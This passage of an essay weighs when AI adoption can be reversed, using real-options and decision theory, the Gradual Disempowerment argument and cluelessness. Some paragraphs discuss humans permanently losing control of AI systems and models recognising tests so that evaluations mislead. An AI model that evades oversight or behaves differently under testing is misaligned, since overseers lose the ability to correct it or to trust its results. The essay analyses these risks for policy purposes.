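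Users' attachment to a technology can also make it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some compared the loss to losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Attachment delayed the withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it. It might be a greater obstacle if the attached users were a large share of voters, or if they included the officials who had to make the decision.

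### Removing AI from firms and governments

Some American companies have built Chinese models with downloadable weights into their products. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compared this with the spread of telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. According to the joint report, removing such technology once it has spread "takes years and costs American taxpayers billions of dollars".

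This is an argument by analogy, since nobody has measured how long it takes to remove an AI model from the economy. The analogy probably overstates the difficulty in one respect. Engineers have to climb towers and install new hardware to replace Huawei equipment, but a programmer can sometimes replace one language model with another by changing a few lines of code. When Fable 5's filters block a request, it passes the request to an older model.

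In another respect, AI may be harder to remove. A carrier knows which towers it owns, but the committee found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor were using them for work such as customer assistance and coding. If a model helped write a company's software, that software remains after the company stops using the model. Changing the model also won't bring back the people who used to do the work, if the company has dismissed them.

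### Losing skills

Doctors provide some of the best evidence on whether people lose skills when they use AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, and the doctors then used it in some examinations but not others.

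The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The doctors may have become less attentive or less practised at searching unaided, but the study was observational and cannot establish this. The patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods. Such a change is a real concern because even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the later period, which is below the earlier rate without it. Either the AI helped very little or something else made adenomas harder to find.

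The study does not show whether the loss was permanent either, because AI stayed in use at the centres and nobody tested the doctors after a long period without it. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, offers a theory of when such a loss would last. The skill in question is the ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems. Let z be the amount of this skill, from 0 to 1, and s the amount of independent practice that people get. With Battu's illustrative numbers, skill changes at the rate

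4 × s × z² × (1 − z) − (1 − s) × z.

The first part represents relearning and contains z² because people relearn faster when skilled colleagues and teachers are still around. The second part represents forgetting. Without AI, s is 0.85 and skill settles at about 0.95. With the heaviest use of AI, s falls to 0.25, forgetting always exceeds relearning, and skill declines towards zero.

If people then give up AI, s returns to 0.85, but the skill may not. According to the formula, skill recovers by itself if it is still above about 0.05. Below that point, it keeps falling unless people rebuild it through retraining or apprenticeships.

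With these numbers, a profession can lose most of its skill and still recover, unless almost none is left. That is reassuring about three months of AI in Polish hospitals, but less so about a generation of doctors who never learn to search unaided. However, the numbers are not estimates from data, and the trap exists only because Battu assumes that relearning becomes disproportionately harder as skill disappears. In the model, AI that makes people explore more, for instance by proposing competing hypotheses for them to test, builds skill instead.

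### Weights and methods

Releasing a model's weights is more strictly irreversible than any step above it in the table. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online about a week later. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recover the ones people had already downloaded. Safeguards that a developer runs on its own servers, like the new filter for Fable 5, do not apply to copies of a model that people run elsewhere.

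Methods are harder still to take back, because a published method can improve every later model. Even so, technical knowledge can be lost when people stop using it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building a bomb takes practical judgement that designers learn from one another and cannot fully write down. They argued that if designers stopped work for long enough, their successors would have to reinvent part of this knowledge. AI methods are probably harder to lose, since researchers often publish them as working code.

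Releasing a model's weights also makes it easier for users to reverse their choices. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep that version for as long as they like and return to it if a newer one disappoints, while a customer who depends on a hosted model can lose it overnight, as Fable 5's users did. But society will find it harder to reverse the release, and whether that outweighs the benefit to users depends on how dangerous the model is.

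Premise 2 is therefore true of some AI steps and false of others. It gives a strong reason to hesitate before releasing the weights of a dangerous model, and a weaker one before offering the same model as a service that the company can switch off. It gives little reason to avoid training the model, as long as the company can keep it secure and under control. If the company cannot, training may lead directly to the situation in the last row of the table, because people who have lost control of an AI system can no longer count on being able to switch it off or correct it.

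### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control through a long series of small steps, without any jump in AI's abilities or any AI system plotting against them. Many other accounts of losing control involve a sudden event, such as an AI system escaping from a laboratory.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
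2. They also serve people because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. As AI takes over this work, firms and states will need people less, and people will find it harder to steer them.
4. Competition will push firms and states to hand over work and decisions even if their leaders have doubts, because those that refuse will fall behind.
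5. Losses in one area will spread. Companies that grow rich from AI can, for instance, use their money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens to them, and perhaps unable even to meet their basic needs.

Step 2 is central to the argument. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People have money to spend mainly because someone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future in which no one does to states funded by oil revenue. Such states rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

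Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared the money out, the problem would shift from the economy to the state. Citizens would have an income, but they would rely for it on a government that no longer depended on them.

Each step might be reversible by itself. A firm can rehire an accountant, and a ministry can cancel a contract. But the whole process could be irreversible, because people reverse such steps by using their votes, labour, money and ability to refuse orders, and they would be losing these. Economic growth might also hide the loss. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society could adopt AI slowly and carefully, with no dramatic failure at any stage, and still be unable to go back.

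Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička argues that people would notice, organise and fight back, perhaps well before AI could do most of their work, because just expecting it to arrive can cause conflict. The future might then branch or reverse, rather than decline steadily as Kulveit and colleagues foresee.

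Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they think pressure from several directions at once would make this hard. Jedlička is surely right that some people will resist. But past resistance worked partly because employers and governments needed the people who were resisting, and a strike achieves little if the employer can do without the strikers. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether strong opposition will form while people still have that leverage.

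History is of limited help, because no state or economy has ever managed without people. Oil states are the nearest comparison, and not all of them support the pessimistic view. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of wealth if they already exist when it arrives. Slower adoption of AI would give people more time to build such institutions, but it would also make each year's loss of influence smaller and easier to ignore.

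## What does decision theory say about choices that cannot be undone?

An irreversible step can be the right one. Surgeons amputate infected limbs and governments flood valleys to build dams, sometimes for good reasons. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, helps people judge whether to take such a step now or wait. Economists have worked out the main results since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about land and factories.

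### A worked example

Suppose a society is deciding whether to adopt a new technology, and only two periods matter, perhaps this decade and the next. Full adoption yields 10 in each period if the technology is harmless and −30 in each period if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 0.2, not adopting it yields 0, and both periods count equally.

One period of adoption is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If adoption is irreversible, adopting now means adopting for both periods, which is worth 4. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis that compared only adopting now with never adopting would therefore favour adoption.

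But suppose the society waits one period, and by then everyone knows whether the technology is harmful. The society gains nothing in the first period. In the second, it adopts the technology only if the technology is harmless, which gives a 0.8 chance of gaining 10. Waiting is worth 8, twice as much as adopting now. If nobody learns anything during the wait, the society faces the same gamble with only one period left, and waiting is worth 2.

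If the society could also adopt now and stop later, it would get 2 on average in the first period and 8 in the second, or 10 in total.

| Choice | Worth if time reveals the truth | Worth if nobody learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 4 | 4 |
| Adopt now, with freedom to stop | 10 | 4 |
| Wait one period | 8 | 2 |

In the table, waiting is better only when adoption is irreversible and we would learn in the meantime whether the technology is harmful. The chance of harm is 0.2 in every case, so uncertainty alone does not justify delay.

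Freedom to stop doesn't protect anyone from harm in the first period. The figure of 10 includes a 20% chance of losing 30 before the society stops. If the harm were human extinction or a permanent loss of control, there would be no second period in which to stop, so adoption would be irreversible regardless of any plan to stop.

Stopping may also be possible but costly. If abandoning a harmful technology costs c, adopting now is worth 10 − 0.2c, which is more than waiting as long as c is below 10. So a society should adopt at once if abandoning the technology would cost less than the benefit of one good period. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) found the same pattern for firms in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*. A firm is more willing to invest now if it can sell capacity later, and less willing if it can expand later.

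The result also depends on the chance of harm. With these payoffs, waiting for the truth beats irreversible adoption if the chance of harm is above one in seven, or about 14%. If the only alternative were never adopting, adoption would still be the better choice up to 25%, so the option to wait changes the decision between 14% and 25%. Below 14%, the society should take the irreversible step immediately. Supporters of building AI slowly therefore need to show more than that harm is possible. Deciding what to do if nobody can supply a probability is a further problem.

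Waiting rarely shows for certain whether a technology is harmful. Suppose it gives the society time only for a test that is right with probability a, whether or not the technology is harmful. If the society adopts only after a reassuring result, waiting is worth 8a − 6(1 − a). If the test is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 5.2, which is better than adopting now. If it is right 70% of the time, waiting is worth only 3.8, and the society should not wait. A test is less accurate, and so less worth waiting for, when AI models can tell it from real use.

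### Quasi-option value

Economists call the gain from learning before making an irreversible choice "quasi-option value". In the worked example, waiting is worth 8 with learning and 2 without it, so the quasi-option value is 6.

The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land or preserve it, when development would be permanent and nobody yet knew what the land would be worth if preserved. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version of the model. Let D be the later benefit of developing the land, P the later benefit of preserving it, and E the average over everything that might turn out to be true. For someone who has preserved the land so far,

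quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

The first term is the expected payoff if people learn the truth before choosing, and the second is the expected payoff if they choose based on the averages. The difference can't be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. As Fisher points out, the option to postpone is valuable in this model only because people learn by waiting.

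Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result, using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. This became known as the irreversibility effect. The values in the worked example are also plain averages, with no adjustment for risk.

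Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, uses these results to argue that AI systems designed to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early. This is true of a system that treats every decision as final. But the value of waiting is itself an expected value, so a system that planned ahead would take it into account.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that a society should adopt now only if the benefit of doing so exceeds the sum of two values: the quasi-option value and the value of being able to adopt later even without learning anything, which Traeger calls the simple option value. Comparing the benefit with the quasi-option value alone is an easy mistake. With the 80% test, the quasi-option value is 3.2 and the simple option value is 2, for a sum of 5.2. Adopting now is worth 4, which is more than the quasi-option value but less than the sum, so waiting is still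 better.

Dixit and Pindyck, two economists who study investment, use "option value" differently, to mean the value of waiting minus the value of the best now-or-never choice. In the worked example, waiting is worth 8 and the best now-or-never choice is worth 4, so their option value is 4. The society should give up at most that much for the chance to wait.

There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, the cost of committing at once instead of taking another year to learn was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. We can't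 infer much about AI from either study, but together they suggest that nobody should assume the value of waiting is large just because it exists in theory.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) notes that the original theory also assumes that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can learn about AI's harms only by using it, waiting is worth much less.

### Why good news does not matter

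Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, described irreversible investment as a tradeoff between the extra returns from committing early and the information gained by waiting. An earlier version, Bernanke (1980), gave the rule that an investor should commit now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal a mistake multiplied by the size of that mistake.

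In the worked example, waiting one period loses 2 on average. There is a 0.2 chance of learning that adoption was a mistake, in which case a society that had already adopted would lose 30 in the second period. Waiting avoids this expected loss of 6, so it is better by 4.

The rule implies the "bad news principle". *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) explains that, for a given level of current earnings from a project, the decision to invest now depends only on how bad the possible bad news is. How good the good news might be doesn't matter, because an investor who waits will still collect the resulting profits when it arrives.

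For example, suppose a harmless technology would yield 1,000 in the second period instead of 10. Adopting now would be worth 2 + 800 − 6 = 796 and waiting would be worth 800, so waiting would still be better by 4.

This weakens one argument for hurrying. If AI would eventually cure most cancers whether or not people waited a year to adopt it, the size of that benefit is not a reason to skip the wait. But losses during that year do count, including the patients who die. If a harmless technology yielded 15 in both periods, adopting now and waiting would each be worth 12. Very large benefits also count if delay permanently reduces them, for instance by missing a chance that never returns.

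Bernanke illustrated the value of waiting with the example of a newly formed cartel of oil exporters. Nobody knows how long the cartel will last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy, which are better if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which are better if it survives. Both kinds make money in either case, and idle funds earn nothing. Even so, investors may build neither for a while, because they could not convert the wrong machines into the right ones. If the cartel survives long enough, they conclude that it will last and invest heavily in saving energy.

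According to Bernanke, such a pause is more likely when the two outcomes differ greatly and neither is nearly certain. He also wrote that uncertainty does not affect the decision if people are unlikely to reduce it soon. Nordström doubts that time will resolve governments' uncertainty about AI, which would weaken this case for waiting if correct.

### How much better than its cost should a project be?

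*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example from business. A factory costs $800 to build and will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now gains $300. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is worth $386 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average. It should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642, because below that cost the sales missed by waiting outweigh the risk of a low price.

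Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* popularized the "real options" approach, which treats the chance to invest like a financial option, where the owner has the right but not the duty to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option, so it should count the option's value as part of the cost of investing.

In the standard model, which Pindyck credits to McDonald and Siegel, the firm should invest only when the value of the project reaches the threshold

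V* = I × β / (β − 1),

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here I is the cost of investing, which the firm cannot recover. The volatility σ measures how much the project's value typically moves in a year, and r is the interest rate on a safe loan. The cost of waiting, δ, is the yearly income the firm gives up by not owning the project (for an apartment building, the rent), as a share of the project's value.

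The table applies the formula with an interest rate of 4%.

| Yearly volatility (σ) | Cost of waiting (δ) | Value needed before investing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.42 times the cost |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 times the cost |
| 30% | 4% | 2.76 times the cost |
| 20% | 8% | 1.39 times the cost |

Pindyck considers volatility of 20% or 30% conservative for many projects. A firm facing that much volatility should delay many profitable projects. But a higher cost of waiting lowers the threshold for investing considerably, and if waiting cost nothing, the firm would never invest.

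The firm in this model never learns what its project will finally be worth, because the value keeps changing. It waits to invest until the value is far enough above the cost to justify the risk of a later fall. A society that applied the same reasoning to AI would go ahead without proof of safety once the benefits exceeded the downsides by a large enough margin, and it would require a larger margin the more uncertain it was.

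However, V is the project's value to the firm. If an AI system harms people who are neither its owners nor its customers, and the law does not make the firm pay, the harm does not lower V. The firm could follow the formula and still adopt AI too early from everyone else's point of view.

### When people who expect to learn more should be less careful

The prospect of learning made it better to hold back in the worked example, but it can also justify taking less precaution now. Suppose someone is saving for a large medical bill she may face in ten years. If she finds out that a test next year will show whether she will need the treatment, she can reasonably save less this year, since she will have nine years to save if the result is bad.

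This possibility arises when people choose how much to do as well as whether to do it. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their results for all-or-nothing choices, or for benefits proportional to the size of the step. Releasing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, but how far to scale up AI is a matter of degree.

Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a general condition for how the prospect of better information should affect the size of the step people take now. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates it. Better information spreads out what people may later believe. A good test will leave them nearly sure of harm or nearly sure of safety, whereas a poor one will leave them somewhere in between. Taking a slightly larger step today changes the best result they can achieve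 later, by an amount that depends on what they then believe. If this amount falls on average as beliefs spread out, people who expect better information should take a smaller step now, and if it rises on average, they should take a larger one.

In one of Epstein's cases, a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm that expects to learn the price should buy fewer machines. If they can't, it may do better to buy more, because with few machines it could not expand much if the price turned out to be high.

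In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich stated a condition on people's preferences. It compares risk aversion, how strongly people dislike a gamble, with prudence, how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. In their model, better information later justifies more caution now if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Let u be the benefit people get from consumption, with one dash for each time it is differentiated. The condition is then

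−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′).

For a common type of preference, with constant relative risk aversion γ, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c, where c is consumption. The condition holds only if γ is below 1. Economists often use values above 1, and at those values, people in the model who expect to learn more, like the woman awaiting her test, should be less cautious now.

*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) shows that a model of global warming need not meet Epstein's condition. People cannot easily remove greenhouse gases they have already emitted, but they can emit less if they learn that warming is worse than they thought. Irreversibility restricts them only if the news might be so bad that they would want emissions below zero. Otherwise, they can fully adjust later, and expecting to learn may justify higher emissions today.

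The same question applies to AI. If a company learns that its models are more dangerous than it thought, will it be enough to stop scaling up, or will people wish they could scale back down? Stopping may be enough for a hosted model whose risks grow with use, but it would not be if dangerous weights were already on a million computers.

Narain and colleagues, two of whom helped build the original theory, think the irreversibility effect holds more widely than these results suggest. They argue that the condition given by Gollier and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary, so caution may still be right when the condition fails. They regard the real exceptions as special cases that probably don't matter in practice. They also define the effect more broadly, so that it holds if people who expect better information choose at least as close to the most flexible option as people who don't.

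On this definition, the firm that buys more machines is not an exception, because doing more can sometimes be the more flexible choice. That seems right. A country that trained no capable AI models for ten years, for example, would avoid some irreversible steps, but it might also have few people who could judge or control such a model. The theory favours keeping options open, and whether this means doing less depends on the case.

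### Precaution can be irreversible too

Pindyck later made a related point in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But preventing pollution may require investments that nobody can recover, such as new equipment in power stations, which is a reason to wait until people know whether those investments are necessary. The OECD describes the same conflict over global warming, where delaying spending on prevention gives people time to learn more but also lets the warming continue.

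Suppose that in the worked example, the society must build an inspection system to hold back adoption, and that the system costs 5 and has no other use. Waiting is then worth 3, less than the 4 from adopting now. But if a harmful technology would do damage of 40 a period instead of 30, adopting now would be worth nothing, and the inspections would be worth their cost. Whether the irreversibility of adoption outweighs that of spending on precaution depends on how bad the harm might be, how likely it is, and how much of the spending is unrecoverable.

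Some ways of slowing AI involve much larger unrecoverable losses than others. If a company postpones a release for three months, it loses little beyond the benefits lost in those months. A government that required special monitoring hardware in every data centre would incur far larger losses that could not be recovered. The theory therefore favours precautions that people can undo with little loss, for the same reason that it favours reversible steps in AI.

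### Starting with a pilot

*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the 2026 model of a firm adopting AI, adds a small pilot to the options of adopting fully and waiting. The firm learns over time how good AI has become, and a pilot also improves the firm's ability to use it, for instance by teaching staff to check the system's output.

In the model's main numerical example, full deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12. AI quality is now 1, and the firm expects it to rise to 1.8 in the next period. Much depends on the installed system's modularity, meaning how much of that improvement it can absorb without a new installation.

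| Share of improvement absorbed | Deploy now | Run a pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

If the system can absorb only 20% of the improvement, a pilot beats both deploying and waiting. At 80%, the firm should deploy at once, because it can benefit now and still get most of the later improvement. The break-even point is about 48%.

Faster progress can make the pilot more attractive. If the firm expects quality to reach 2.4 instead of 1.8, a pilot for the less modular system is worth 0.726, while full deployment is worth only 0.016. In this example, rapid progress is a reason to avoid getting stuck with an early version, though a firm might take it as a reason to commit before it falls behind.

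Even a small, polished pilot beats waiting only if what the firm's staff learn from it is still useful for the later system and worth more than the pilot costs. In this example, the firm should pay at most about 0.22 for the pilot.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model's author works for a firm that invests in AI. The model also leaves out harm to anyone else, so a pilot that is good for a hospital's budget could still be bad for its patients.

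## What if no probabilities can be given?

The case for waiting in the worked example depended on a 0.2 chance of harm. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can give that probability, or experts give very different ones. *‘We simply do not know’*, an article on regulation, mentions an AI catastrophe as a possible example of this, because people can describe the outcome but cannot say how likely it is.

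Even if we can't give a probability that the technology is harmful, we still have the payoffs. Adopting it now, with no way back, yields 20 over the two periods if it is harmless and −60 if it is harmful. Waiting one period to learn the truth yields 10 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. Decision theorists have rules for choosing between options from payoffs alone.

### Maximin and minimax regret

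Someone who follows the maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who follows minimax regret also considers missed opportunities, and picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances.

| Choice | Yield if harmless | Yield if harmful | Worst yield | Largest regret |
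|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 20 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Wait one period | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Both rules favour waiting. Maximin ranks waiting and never adopting equally, but waiting is at least as good whether or not the technology is harmful, so the society has no reason to give it up permanently. People who use probabilities will also wait if they think the chance of harm is greater than one in seven. People can therefore agree to wait even if they disagree about how likely harm is or how to reason about it.

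Maximin has a poor reputation as a general rule. A society that followed it would refuse a technology that might bring a gain of a million, for fear of losing 1. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for most regulation because it is likely to make people worse off, but finds it attractive under four conditions, including that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Minimax regret does count the missed million, but its ranking of two choices can change when a third becomes available.

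### When the status quo is dangerous

So far, every loss in the example comes from adoption. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which the technology is harmless but a disaster, perhaps a pandemic, strikes in the first period. The society will lose 90 unless it has already adopted the technology in full. Adopting now still yields 20. Waiting yields −80, because the society loses 90 and then gains 10.

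Waiting now has a worst outcome of −80 and a largest regret of 100. Adopting at once has a worst outcome of −60 and a largest regret of 60, so both rules favour it.

Both rules favor adopting now if the disaster is large enough. Maximin does so when the loss from the disaster exceeds 70, and minimax regret when it exceeds 50, so the two rules disagree between those figures. For someone who does use probabilities, adopting now can be the better choice even if the disaster is unlikely. If the technology has a 20% chance of causing harm, the chance of disaster only has to be above about 4.4%.

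A supporter of waiting could win the argument back by adding a fourth possibility, in which adoption leads to a loss of 1,000. Neither rule accounts for how likely a possibility is, so either side could keep changing the answer by imagining a worse disaster. Using these rules for AI requires a way to decide which possibilities to include.

### What ambiguity does to option value

People who can't give an exact probability can often give a range. Experts might agree that the chance of harm is between 0.1 and 0.3 but be unable to narrow it further. Economists call this ambiguity. In many of their models, people who dislike ambiguity judge each choice by the least favourable probability in the range.

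Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, applied this to a firm that owns a patent and must decide when to build a factory that has no other use. An increase in ordinary risk makes the unused patent more valuable and an increase in ambiguity makes it less valuable, but both make the firm more inclined to wait. The worked example gives the same results.

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait | Advantage of waiting |
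|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm is 0.2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| More risk: 15 or −50 a period instead of 10 or −30 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| More ambiguity: chance of harm is 0.1 to 0.3 | −4 | 7 | 11 |

More risk leaves the average result of adopting unchanged, but a society that waits can collect the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. With more ambiguity, the society treats the chance of harm as 0.3. This makes both choices look worse, especially adopting, because a society that waits can still refuse the technology.

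Ambiguity can also make waiting less attractive. In an example from *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004), an investor can pay 145 for a project worth 150. Next period the project will be worth either 225 or 75, but the investor values money then at only a fifth of money now. If the investor is sure that the chance of a rise is one half, waiting is worth 8 and investing now is worth 5, so the investor waits. If the chance might be as low as a quarter, waiting is worth only 4, so the investor buys at once.

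This investor escapes the uncertainty by investing, because the payoff is a known sum, while the firm with the patent takes on more uncertainty by building its factory. Adopting AI looks more like building the factory, since most of the doubt is about what happens afterwards. But someone who thinks that a future without advanced AI is the more dangerous unknown, and that AI would make the future secure, could use Miao and Wang's result to argue for speed.

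Both results also depend on judging by the worst probability in the range, which is a milder form of maximin. Someone who took the middle of the range, 0.2, would decide as if there were no ambiguity.

### Robust decision making

Policy analysts have a more practical method, called robust decision making. The analyst looks for a strategy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if another strategy would do better in the most likely one. Lempert and Popper trace the method to their work at RAND in the early 1990s, on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Lempert and colleagues later applied it to sustainable development over a century.

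1. People list their goals, the actions open to them, the things they are unsure about, and one or more models connecting these.
2. A computer runs each proposed strategy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Analysts find the futures in which a strategy does badly and work out what those futures have in common.
4. People use these failures to revise the strategy or design a new one, and the computer tests it again.
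5. People compare the strategies that are left and decide which weaknesses they can live with.

Probabilities may come in at the last step, when the analyst works out how likely the bad futures would have to be before another strategy became the better choice. The analyst leaves people to argue about whether those futures are that likely. The 4.4% above is such a threshold.

In the example with three possibilities, adopting now fails if the technology is harmful, and waiting fails if the disaster comes. An analyst might therefore propose that the society adopt the technology at a fifth of full scale, direct it at preventing the disaster, and expand or end the programme after one period. Suppose this limited programme would avert two-thirds of the damage.

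| Choice | Harmless | Harmful | Disaster that adoption would avert | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 20 | −60 | 20 | 60 |
| Wait one period | 10 | 0 | −80 | 100 |
| Limited programme | 12 | −6 | −18 | 38 |

The limited programme is not the best choice in any column, but it ranks first under both maximin and minimax regret. This result rests on the generous assumptions that the society can end the programme and that a small amount of the technology would prevent most of the damage. If one dangerous AI model could do permanent harm, running it at a fifth of full scale might not help.

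Lempert (2015) recommends strategies that change as new information comes in. The planners choose things to watch, called signposts, and decide beforehand what they will do when one reaches a certain level. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a safety valve in climate policy, which keeps emissions falling but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive. A government could similarly let companies release AI models freely until tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and require approval from then on.

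Nordström suggests such adaptive methods for public bodies that use AI, and warns that putting off a decision can itself cause serious losses.

Signposts are useful only if people can read them in time, which is difficult with AI. If a government had promised to act once AI progress reached twice the historical rate, officials would have been left arguing about whether that point had passed, because METR's estimate for Anthropic was so wide. Test results are also unreliable signposts if models can recognise the tests. Planners can allow for this by acting well before the level they think is dangerous, but an adaptive plan will then often be slow in practice.

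### Are the consequences of slowness any easier to foresee?

One objection is that if nobody can foresee the results of fast AI development, nobody can foresee the results of slow development either. The philosopher James Lenman gave a very general version of this objection in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argued that almost all the consequences of any act are hidden from us in this way, so the few we can see give us only a weak reason to choose it.

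In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) shows that even helping an old lady across the road has consequences that nobody can foresee. It delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive, and so everything their descendants do. These effects neither fade nor cancel out. If an act has 10,000 hidden effects of equal size, each good or bad at random, the net effect is typically about 80 times the size of a single one, so nobody can know whether helping her will turn out for the best.

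Greaves thinks people can still decide sensibly in such cases. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does, so the two cancel when people compare expected values. Giving equal odds to possibilities we know nothing about is generally risky. Someone who has not seen a book could put the chance that it is red at one half, because it is either red or not, or at one in ten, if they count ten possible colours. But Greaves argues that equal odds are right when the stories are mirror images. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* replies that these cases do not really differ from the harder ones, and that our position is worse than Greaves believes.

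The speed of AI development is one of the harder cases. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are some reasons to expect one act to have systematically better unforeseen effects, other reasons to expect the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, paying for bed nets against malaria saves children's lives, but it also changes the size of the population, which could be good or bad and could matter more than the lives saved directly. Similarly, slowing AI development would give people more time for safety research but leave them exposed for longer to diseases and other dangers that AI might reduce. These reasons are of different kinds, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

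This is a powerful objection to any argument that counts the unknown harms of AI but leaves out those of delay, because not knowing the harms of either gives us no reason to prefer slowness.

We can represent complex cluelessness with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose again that the chance of harm is between 0.1 and 0.3, and leave out the disaster. At 0.1, adopting now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 9. At 0.3, adopting now is worth −4 and waiting 7. Greaves considers several rules for such cases. On a liberal rule, a choice is permissible unless some other choice is better at every probability in the set, so the society may adopt now or wait. On a restrictive rule, a choice is permissible only if no other choice is better at any probability in the set, so none of the society's choices is permissible, including never adopting.

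The restrictive rule is of little use to people who have to act. The liberal rule seems more reasonable. It rules out never adopting, because waiting is better at every probability in the range, but it does not favour waiting over adopting now. Given the same range, the firm in Nishimura and Ozaki's model would wait, because it judges by the worst probability. Missing probabilities therefore support caution only for people who accept some further reason to give more weight to the bad end of the range.

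*Clues for Consequentialists* offers a partial answer. Even if people cannot foresee the results of a single act, they can have good evidence that some patterns of action tend to turn out better than others. Testing things before committing to them may be one of the better patterns. If so, the best evidence about slowing AI will come from what happened when people slowed or hurried other technologies, rather than from guesses about the distant future.

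### The precautionary principle

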